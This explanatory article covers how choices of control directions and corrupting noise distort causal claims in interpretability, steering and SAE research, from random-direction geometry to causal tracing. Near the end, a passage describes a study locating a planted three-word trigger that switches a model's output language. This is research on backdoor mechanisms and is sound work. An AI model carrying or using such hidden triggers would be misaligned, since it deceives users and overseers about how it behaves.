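# Perturbation baselines in interpretability, steering and adversarial robustness experiments: how they confound causal claims

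## What a perturbation experiment compares, and why the comparison can mislead

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of it relies on perturbation experiments, in which a researcher changes part of the network's input or internal state, runs the network, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, the altered part presumably matters. Steering research, which edits a model's internal state to change its behaviour, and adversarial robustness research, which looks for small input changes that cause errors, use the same kind of experiment. All three fields need a comparison, because almost any change will affect the output if it is large enough.

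A network computes in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, in which the activation of most interest is usually the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B (an open model from Meta), and sometimes tens of thousands in large models. Many researchers suppose that a concept such as sentiment or refusal corresponds to a direction in this space, and many perturbation experiments are attempts to show that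 a particular direction has the effect that its label describes.

### Four interventions

Write x for an input, h for an activation, and a prime (′) for the changed version.

Adding a vector pushes the activation along a chosen direction:

h′ = h + c·v

Here v is a vector of length 1 and c is the strength of the push. When the aim is to change behaviour, v is a steering vector. A common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), takes pairs of prompts, one showing the behaviour and one not, and uses the mean difference between their activations.

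Ablating removes the information in a component, such as one neuron or one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens), by overwriting its output a with an uninformative value r:

a′ = r

The value may be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its output on some other input.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on another input, x̃:

h′(x) = h(x̃)

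*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of saving an activation from a model's run on "The Louvre is in" and pasting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation is related to the landmark.

Perturbing an input leaves the inside of the network alone:

x′ = x + δ

The change δ might be a faint pattern over the pixels of an image, and researchers usually cap its size.

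In all four cases the effect, E, is the difference in some output measure between the changed run and the unchanged one. The measure may be the probability of an answer, a score for a behaviour, or the KL divergence, which expresses how far one output probability distribution is from another.

### The control is part of the claim

An effect on its own is weak evidence of what caused it. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that a change in behaviour after steering may come from the intended concept, from a direction that disrupts the model broadly, or from an accident of how the vector was built. Directions with no intended meaning can also have effects. In a steering experiment on story generation, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) included one random direction as a control, and at one of the higher strengths that direction lowered an outcome labelled "social" by 6.6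 percentage points.

"This direction matters" is always shorthand for "this direction matters more than the control", or E(v) > E(control). The comparison condition is the perturbation baseline, and a direction that researchers perturb only for comparison is a control direction. Swapping the control changes the claim. Of the claims "this vector shifts sentiment more than a random vector of the same length" and "this vector shifts sentiment more than a vector made from the same prompts with the labels scrambled", one can be true while the other is false.

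Ideally, the test and the control would differ only in the property under study, but choices that may look like technical details often introduce other differences.

One confound is the direction of the perturbation. Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and its later layers use only the horizontal coordinate. A researcher has a vector for "formality" that happens to be nearly horizontal, and compares it with a vertical control. The formality vector changes the output much more than the control does, but so would any other nearly horizontal vector, whatever it represented.

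Size is the easiest difference to spot: a push of length 8 will tend to beat a push of length 2. The usual repair is norm-matching, which gives both pushes the same Euclidean length. Equal length does not guarantee an equal dose, though. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the length of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so a push that is large at layer 3 may be trivial at layer 30. Even within one layer the dose can vary. Luo and colleagues look at off-target KL, the KL divergence that a perturbation causes on prompts unrelated to the behaviour under test. For small pushes it is approximately

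½ · c² · vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that records how strongly the output distribution reacts to small moves in each direction. Norm-matching fixes c and leaves vᵀFv free. If that term is a hundred times larger for the tested vector than for the control, the tested vector causes a hundred times the general disruption at the same length, and the control would need to be ten times longer to catch up.

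The replacement value plays a similar role in ablation and patching. If a neuron outputs about 5 on every input and later layers rely on that constant, setting it to zero breaks the model, but setting it to its mean has almost no effect. Zero ablation makes the neuron look essential even though it carries no information about the input. The damage comes from an off-distribution activation, one unlike any the network produces on ordinary inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and call the mean "slightly more principled". In patching, the source prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where it handles the language.

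The comparison can also mislead when researchers search more for the steering vector than for the control, because the best of fifty random tries will usually beat a single try. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers build candidate vectors at many layers and token positions and often keep the one with the strongest or most interpretable effect. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, explicitly treat steering as a search, by default with 50 trials over all layers and nine strengths per concept. If the control gets a single try at the chosen setting, part of the gap between it and the steering vector comes from the extra searching.

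Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, calculate the gain from picking the best of many random changes to a network's weights, and add that their theory applies equally to a search for steering directions. When the score responds linearly to the changes, the best of N random draws gains about √(2 log N) standard deviations, regardless of the number of dimensions. The formula is accurate only for large N, but the effect is already sizeable for small N. The best of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution, for example, is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Fifty trials of a tuning procedure are not independent draws, so this figure illustrates the effect but can't be used as a correction factor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) starts from a well-known example of the same mistake in neuroscience. In 2009 researchers put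 a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

### Random directions in a large space

The most common control in this literature is an isotropic random direction, which is drawn uniformly from all directions in activation space. To make one, a researcher draws d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, where d is the number of dimensions, and rescales the resulting vector to length 1.

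The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their alignment. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, gives a short argument for how this cosine varies when a tested vector is compared with a random unit vector in d dimensions. Rotating the axes so that the tested vector lies along the first one makes the cosine equal to the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The first coordinate's distribution is also symmetric around zero, so the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

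Random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are almost always nearly orthogonal, a piece of folklore that Cai, Fan and Jiang made precise in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013). The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use a lot, and 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that at 768 dimensions, more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero. Luo and colleagues compared 320 isotropic directions with a steering vector in Qwen3-14B and measured a standard deviation of 0.014, which matches the formula for about 5,000 dimensions.

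A random direction has almost no component along the tested direction, which is useful in a control. But it also has almost no component along any other particular direction, including those the network is sensitive to. Suppose the later layers respond to only 10 of 4,096 dimensions. A random vector of length 1 has on average 10/4,096 of its squared length in those dimensions, so its component there is about 0.05 long. A tested vector whose component there is 0.5 long perturbs those dimensions ten times as much, whatever concept it is supposed to represent.

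Real networks seem to be this selective, at least for very small pushes. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) approximated every layer of Llama 3.1 8B by a linear map and multiplied the maps together. Of 4,096 input directions, effectively about seven survived through all the layers. Training seems to create this bottleneck, since the effective number in OLMo 3 7B was about 326 before training and about 42 after.

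*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that small changes to an activation barely alter a trained model's output until they reach a boundary, where the output changes sharply. Untrained models have no such stable regions. The width of these regions depends on direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that sensitivity differs by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most responsive directions tested. It is still unclear why stable regions exist. They may reflect an error-correcting mechanism or just robustness picked up in training. Either way, two pushes of the same length can land on different sides of a boundary, so the gap between test and control can be small at one strength and very large at the next.

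### Unequal variance

Isotropic directions also differ from anything a network normally produces. Across six language models with roughly 5,000 dimensions, *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that 30 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which data vary most) accounted for 40% to 90% of the variation in the residual stream. If the variation were spread evenly across all dimensions, they would account for 0.6%. The imbalance varies widely between models. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small, whereas 309 of 512 directions are required in the small model Pythia-70m.

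The 1/√d rule therefore fails for vectors from a real model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) uses a cutoff of −0.1 for how negative the cosine between adjacent layers' contributions must be to count as meaningful. In the Llama model it studies, each layer's contributions cluster in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between contributions on unrelated tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, twice what the formula gives. The cutoff is therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than the six the formula would imply.

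An isotropic push therefore also moves an activation mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary. The alternative is a covariance-matched direction, which is random but has components that vary and correlate like those of real activations. The model can respond very differently to the two. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports that, at an early layer of GPT-2 small, the model was much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to covariance-matched ones.

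Directions with high variance can have less influence on a model's output than random directions. Quemy pushed the final-layer activations of GPT-2 small along different directions at equal length and measured the KL divergence of the output. It was 0.56 on average for random directions and only 0.12 for the eight directions with the highest variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a consistent result for a set of instruction-tuned models, in which the direction that determines the next token lay, on average, nearly at right angles to the main axes of variance. An early layer of GPT-2 small shows the opposite pattern to its final layer, so the strength of a control has to be measured at the layer in question.

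### Null distributions, specificity and three outcomes

Testing a single control direction doesn't show how much effects vary between controls. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* acknowledges this limitation of its one random direction. The comparison needs a null distribution, which is the spread of effects to expect if the claimed property were absent. Researchers draw many controls, measure the effect of each, and see where the tested effect falls among them.

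However, "absent" can mean several things. Luo and colleagues use three kinds of null. The first is isotropic random directions, which match the tested vector only in scale. The second is random directions within the top eight principal components, which also stay in the region where activations vary most. For the third, they rebuild the steering vector from the same prompt pairs using the same method, but randomly flip which member of each pair counts as positive, which removes the consistent labelling. A tested vector may fall far outside one of these null distributions but well inside another.

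Most authors want to establish specificity, meaning that the effect is due to the named concept or component and not to perturbation in general. When a better baseline replaces a poor one, three outcomes are possible for such a claim.

Say a team reports that a vector raises a formality score by 10 points while isotropic directions raise it by 1. The claim is reversed if better-matched controls raise the score by 10 points or more, because the difference that carried the conclusion has vanished or changed sign. (The model may still have a formality direction. The experiment has just stopped being evidence for it.)

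The claim becomes narrower if only a weaker version survives. For example, the vector might outperform every random perturbation that disrupts the model equally, yet be indistinguishable from vectors made with scrambled labels. Luo and colleagues found this kind of result for the average effect of a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user.

The claim is confirmed if the effect remains when measured against the better baseline. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared CAA vectors at 109 settings with three sets of controls, which were matched for length, built from shuffled labels, or matched for off-target KL. The CAA vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three sets of controls stayed near zero. Even with this result, the paper does not claim that the direction is a unique representation of the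 behaviour inside the model.

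## Sparse autoencoder errors and the random direction used to judge them

In 2024, conclusions about the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depended on whether researchers compared those errors with isotropic or covariance-matched random directions. SAEs are small networks that researchers train to break activations into parts that people can interpret. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a language model may represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. An SAE therefore learns a long list of directions, usually called features, and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them.

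Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general design as two steps:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

SAE(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step encodes an activation x as a much longer vector z, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. The second step decodes z back into activation space. Each column of W_dec is a feature direction, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that feature. The SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in z, so a lower L0 means a sparser z. The SAE is trained to keep SAE(x) close to x and z sparse.

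The two aims conflict, so the copy is never exact. The difference, x − SAE(x), is called the reconstruction error. It matters because researchers want to study the features in place of the activation, which is risky if the model relies on what the SAE leaves out. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites evidence that reconstruction errors can degrade a model to the level of one trained with only 10% of the computing power. But any error of that size might do some damage, so it helps to compare an SAE's error with a random one of the same size.

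### Gurnee's result

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, made that comparison in GPT-2 small. The SAEs came from another researcher, Joseph Bloom, and had 32 features for each of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or 24,576 in all. Gurnee ran 2 million tokens of text through the model, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. At one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced every token's activation with one of the following:

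- the SAE reconstruction
- a random point at the same distance ε from the original activation
- a random vector at the same angle to the original, with the length of either the original or the reconstruction
- the original activation, rescaled to the length of the reconstruction
- the reconstruction, rescaled to the length of the original

At every layer, the reconstruction changed the output more than the random point did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high and an increase in loss (the model's error in predicting the actual next token) 2 to 4 times as high. Random vectors at the same angle did about as little harm as random points at the same distance, as the geometry of high-dimensional spaces suggests.

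Gurnee's last two substitutions show that the harm came from the direction of the error rather than from shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to produce reconstructions that are too short. Shortening the original activation had almost no effect on the output, and restoring the reconstruction to full length slightly increased the KL divergence.

Another possibility was that SAE errors at different tokens reinforce each other, while independent random errors do not. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at only the 32nd token and measured the effect on that token and the ones after it. The effects were smaller, but the reconstruction's KL divergence was still more than twice the control's at the 32nd token and, with one exception in layer 11, at the 33rd. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

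The gap also varied widely between tokens. Gurnee drew 500 random points for each of several tokens at layer 6, giving each token its own null distribution. Many reconstructions fell near the middle of their token's distribution, but others fell far outside it.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and proposed using the gap as a standard measure of SAE quality and developing new training methods to close it. But the post also lists reasons to doubt this conclusion, the first being that the random point may have been a bad baseline. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but nearly all of them lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, and the model mostly ignores the other dimensions. About half of a random error's squared length then falls in the dimensions the model mostly ignores. For small errors the KL divergence is proportional to squared length, so an SAE error lying wholly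 inside the subspace would look twice as harmful as the random one, even if nothing else distinguished it. By the same arithmetic, GPT-2 small would produce a ratio of 4.5 if it responded equally to about 170 of its 768 dimensions and ignored the others.

Readers made similar points in the comments on the post. One thought that noise of equal length was probably an unfair comparison, for reasons not yet identified. Another argued that the result might count in favour of SAEs. A random vector is spread thinly over all the features that later layers use, and the model may filter out such small changes. If an SAE has found the right features but assigns them the wrong strengths, its errors fall on a few real features and do more damage. Gurnee liked this argument but replied that it seemed to imply an unusually harmful error at every token, whereas the harm varied between tokens.

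### Activation plateaus and sensitive directions

The idea that models filter out faint changes had already motivated Heimersheim and Mendel's experiments on GPT-2 small. They started from the theory that a network computing with more features than dimensions has to suppress the interference between those features. From this they predicted that small pushes away from a real activation would barely change the output, and that a push towards a feature would take effect at a smaller size than a push in a random direction.

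To test the first prediction, they rotated the last token's activation at an early layer towards random targets. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a synthetic activation drawn from a normal distribution, the output began to change straight away. The flat stretch around a real activation is called an activation plateau, and is effectively a cross-section of a stable region in the residual stream. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, later studied this effect in GPT-2 Large by moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's. The plateaus became flatter with each layer. Freezing the output of the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process tokens separately) removed the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference.

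The second prediction led to sensitive-direction experiments, which compare how far an activation can be pushed along different directions before the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel had no list of true features, so they used the direction from one real activation to another as a stand-in. They rejected isotropic directions, the kind of control behind Gurnee's ratios of 2 to 4.5, because the model was much less sensitive to them.

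### Matching the covariance

To make a covariance-matched direction, a researcher records many activations, computes their covariance matrix Σ, factors it as Σ = LLᵀ, and multiplies L by a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

A covariance-matched direction can be very different from an isotropic one. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one main axis and a variance of 1 along each of a hundred other axes. An isotropic direction has the same expected squared length along all 101 axes, so the main axis accounts for about 1% of the total. A covariance-matched direction has an expected squared length of 100 along the main axis and 100 along the others combined, so the main axis accounts for 50%.

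(Experimenters usually rescale each direction to length 1. This lowers the average share to about a third, because the draws that lean most towards the main axis are also the longest.)

If the later layers responded only to the main axis, a small covariance-matched push would raise the KL divergence about 35 times as much, on average, as an isotropic push of the same length. If they did not respond to the main axis at all, the covariance-matched push would raise the KL divergence less than the isotropic push.

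### The flaw in the replacement

Heimersheim and Mendel's own control had matching covariance, but it had another fault. They pushed each activation x towards a random target, so the direction was x_target − x. Moving a fraction t of the way gives

x + t(x_target − x) = (1 − t)x + t·x_target

The push therefore adds some of the target and removes some of the original activation. An SAE feature direction does not inherently subtract the original activation, and an SAE error need not do so either, so comparing them with this control would be unfair.

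Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified the problem and measured its effect. They replaced the difference between a target and the original activation with the difference between two targets, neither of which was the original:

| Name | Direction | Subtracts the original activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | uniformly random | no |
| Cov-random difference | x_cov − x | yes |
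| Cov-random mixture | x_cov,1 − x_cov,2 | no |
| Real difference | x_real − x | yes |
| Real mixture | x_real,1 − x_real,2 | no |

Here x_cov is a synthetic activation drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and x_real is a real activation from other text. The difference between two synthetic activations has zero mean and a covariance of the same shape, so a cov-random mixture is a covariance-matched direction. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real activations is also a sum of features, some with negative signs.

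Lee and Heimersheim tested all five on the same amount of text as Gurnee, mostly at layer 6, with perturbations of up to 101 units. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 units apart on average. At equal length, both kinds of difference changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures did, and cov-random mixtures changed it much more than isotropic directions did.

The experiment also undercut Heimersheim and Mendel's main finding about sensitive directions. Pushes towards real activations still had a larger effect than pushes towards synthetic ones when both subtracted the original, but there was hardly any gap between the two mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the subtraction had influenced the earlier result. However, both sides of the earlier comparison included the subtraction, so it can't have produced the gap on its own, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain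 why it favoured the real targets. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post, expressing less confidence in the sensitive-direction results and attributing much of the gap to the baseline.

### How much of the SAE gap disappeared

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison with these controls. SAE reconstructions again changed the output much more than isotropic points at the same distance, but their average KL divergence was generally similar to that of the mixtures. At layer 6, it was nearly the same as that of cov-random mixtures for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The paper presents the KL values in charts and doesn't give a ratio to compare with Gurnee's 2 to 4.5.

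At other layers the match was looser. According to an earlier forum version of the work, the reconstructions were sometimes more disruptive than cov-random mixtures and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim didn't know whether this variation came from the baseline, from the SAEs or from peculiarities of certain layers. Real mixtures were slightly more disruptive than cov-random mixtures at every layer, which suggests that covariance captures most but not all of what matters in a realistic control.

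On average, SAE errors are far more harmful than isotropic random errors of the same length, but about as harmful as random errors that resemble differences between activations. The claim that they are far more harmful than random errors in general therefore no longer holds. This correction covers only averages in a single small model. It doesn't explain the tokens on which Gurnee found exceptionally bad reconstructions, because an average can look normal when some individual cases do not.

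A sparse autoencoder that loses information at the same rate as realistic noise may still lose too much. The choice of control does not change the KL divergence of its reconstructions.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers some further support for the milder view, though it comes from a team that worked with Heimersheim. The researchers found plateaus around SAE reconstructions, as there are around real activations. When they pushed an activation towards the reconstruction of a target instead of the target itself, the point at which the output changed most sharply moved only slightly. The model responded a little less to the reconstruction, which suggests that the reconstruction loses some information.

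### What happened to the feature directions

The isotropic baseline had also made SAEs look better than it should have. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that pushing along an SAE feature direction changes the output more than pushing along a random one, which seemed to show that SAEs find directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim tested features that were inactive on the text in question. Features from all the SAEs changed the output more than isotropic directions did, but whether they also changed it more than cov-random mixtures depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

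Features from SAEs with lower L0 had larger effects. Sparser SAEs may find more important features. The forum version mentions another possibility, that their feature directions are closer to the axes along which activations vary most. In that case, part of the difference would be another effect of covariance.

The comparison also included two types of end-to-end SAE, one trained to preserve only the model's output and the other to preserve both the output and the activation. At an L0 of roughly 30, features from the output-only SAEs had the smallest effect of the three types tested, and features from ordinary SAEs had the largest effect for short pushes. This is surprising because one would expect training on the model's output to make features especially influential. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end features are more isotropic, and they caution that equal L0 may not be a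 fair basis for comparison.

End-to-end SAEs tend to produce reconstructions that are further from the original activation than those of ordinary SAEs, yet cause a much lower KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim extended these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. The forum version suggests that such SAEs may achieve their low KL divergence by putting error into parts of the space that activations don't normally occupy. This complicates Gurnee's proposal to treat the gap between SAE errors and isotropic noise as a target. An SAE could close that gap by moving its errors into directions that the model ignores, without finding better features.

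### How later work treats the episode

Engels and colleagues summarise the correction by saying that the effect "disappears" when the control is the difference between two random activations. This leaves out the unexplained variation between layers that Lee and Heimersheim reported. But Engels and colleagues also provide evidence about systematic errors that doesn't depend on any control direction. They tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict the SAE's error, using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE, the linear function explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector in the Gemma tests, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length across all the models.

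SAE errors are partly predictable, which independent random noise would not be, so Gurnee was right that they are systematic. But being systematic doesn't make them unusually harmful for their size. When Engels and colleagues split the error into a part they could predict linearly and a part they could not, each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its length.

The errors may also contain information that a particular task needs. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports that removing the error terms from a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B destroyed the model's performance. A commenter on the post asked whether the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error was responsible. The commenter argued that the explanation would be fairly dull if only the unpredictable part mattered, since that part may be something the SAE introduces rather than features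 it missed.

Some researchers have changed the SAE itself instead of the control direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder stays at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse when the researchers put their reconstructions into the model and measured KL divergence and loss. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random starting point roughly matched the trained SAEs. In a synthetic test with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variance. A low reconstruction error, however one judges its size, is therefore weak evidence that the features are real. (A related control trains SAEs on randomly initialised transformers.)

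### Re-examinations with larger models

*Finding features in transformers* repeated the sensitive-direction test in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, using differences between real activations as the control. SAE features mostly behaved like the control. Directions from contrasting prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin, took effect at much smaller perturbation sizes. The better baseline thus removed the apparent advantage of SAE features, but some candidate features still differed from random directions.

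Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the question in June 2026. Instead of asking whether a direction is sensitive, they asked whether the model is more sensitive to it than to mixtures of it with other directions. They modelled the response to a push v as a function of

Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|ᵖ

where the fᵢ are candidate feature directions, the wᵢ are their sensitivities, and p is the quantity to estimate. If p is 2, splitting a push between two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as concentrating it on one. If p is greater than 2, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long to have the same effect.

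Their strictest control averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations. It has the same construction as a contrastive direction except that the pairs have no concept in common. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra length needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
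| Differences of random pairs | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

The last column, calculated from the formula, shows that the preference for single directions over mixtures is small, even though the intervals for the candidate features exclude 2. The contrastive result also held in five other models, while the SAE result comes only from Gemma.

Isotropic and covariance-matched directions gave very different results in the earlier experiments but give almost the same result here, because the method scales each direction by its own sensitivity before testing mixtures. A direction therefore has no advantage if it lies along an axis that strongly affects the output. The scaling also explains how SAE features can look ordinary in one test and special in the other. They may need as large a perturbation as a random direction does, yet still have more effect than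 their mixtures once differences in sensitivity are removed.

A direction with a p well above 2 isn't necessarily a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that scored highly but did not otherwise behave like features.

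## Causal tracing of facts and the choice of corrupting noise

Causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model stores facts, also uses random vectors. The sparse autoencoder experiments used a random vector as a control for the error under test, whereas causal tracing uses random noise to create the damaged run against which researchers measure every repair. An unsuitable kind of noise can therefore distort all the results.

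### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should lead to "Seattle". They ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save its activations.
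2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the tokens that name the subject, here "The Space Needle".
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the corrupted activation with the saved clean one. The model then continues from there.

The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each of its components comes from a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings in ordinary text. The effect of a restored activation is

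P(correct answer, restored) − P(correct answer, corrupted)

Noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream activation helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject's name. The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At layer 15, restoring the activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

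Meng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had a negligible effect, so they restored windows of ten neighbouring layers. At the last subject token, the best MLP window recovered 6.6 points and the best attention window 1.6. They also restored early residual-stream activations while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values, which removed most of the benefit of the restoration. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not have a similar effect.

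From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also built ROME, an editing method that writes a new fact into the weights of a single MLP.

The paper also tests other kinds of noise. At a standard deviation of σ, the damage was too small to trace. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ worked, as did noise with the mean and covariance of real embeddings, though the effects were smaller. Matching the covariance therefore mattered less here than it did for sparse autoencoder errors. But none of these tests replaced the subject in the prompt with a different real one.

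### Swapping in a real subject

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They paired prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". In symmetric token replacement, each prompt serves as the corrupted version of the other.

The experiment used 145 prompt pairs on GPT-2 XL and restored windows of five MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

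Noise doesn't exaggerate every effect, though. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, token replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results from noise are illusory.

They also looked for important attention heads in GPT-2 small. In one task the model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Adding noise to the second "John" identified a different set of heads than replacing it with "Mary" did. Nearly all the heads belonged to a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, but under two of three metrics noise made one helpful head look harmful. In a task about completing a range of years, the two methods found mostly different heads, and only those from token replacement largely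 agreed with earlier work.

### Why noise can mislead

The first problem is that the noise produces off-distribution activations. In d dimensions, a typical embedding is about σ√d from the average embedding, and Meng and colleagues' noise is about 3σ√d long. A noised embedding is therefore about √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average as a real one. Swapping one random token for another moves the embedding by about 1.4σ√d, less than half as far as the noise.

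Zhang and Nanda offer tentative evidence that noised inputs disrupt the model's normal workings. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name they attend to. On ordinary sentences these heads place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but under noise they split it between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. That could simply mean that the model can no longer identify which name appeared twice, which is the intended effect of the corruption. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which they restored the heads that normally direct the copying heads to the correct name. This fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after token replacement, but recovered only about half of it after noise.

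Noise also removes more than the fact being traced. The model loses the information that the Space Needle is a landmark, that it is in the United States and that its name is English. Restoring any of this could make "Seattle" more likely, so a component that supplies only the subject's general category may appear to store the fact.

The strength of the noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than the original, the model can sometimes still produce the right answer.

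Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, compared noise with real words as ways to corrupt a trigger in a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's developers had planted a three-word Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's embeddings with either noise or those of common words such as "the" and "of", then restored the residual stream at the last token and measured how much of the preference for French returned. The two methods agreed to within about three percentage points at layers 7, 15 and 31, but at layer 3 recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words.

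According to Kulumba and colleagues, noise hid the effect at layer 3 because attention heads there still have to gather the trigger from several tokens, and noise makes those tokens unreadable. The noise also produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags, in six of ten test cases. Its scale was about that of real embeddings, so noise doesn't have to be large to cause problems. Kulumba and colleagues consider their conclusions about the structure of the mechanism unaffected, but a recovery of 47% at layer 3 suggests that the signal reaches the last token somewhat earlier than the noise experiments indicated.

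### What token replacement misses

Token replacement can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it can't find components that recognise a political leader or establish that the answer is a country, because those behave the same way in both prompts.

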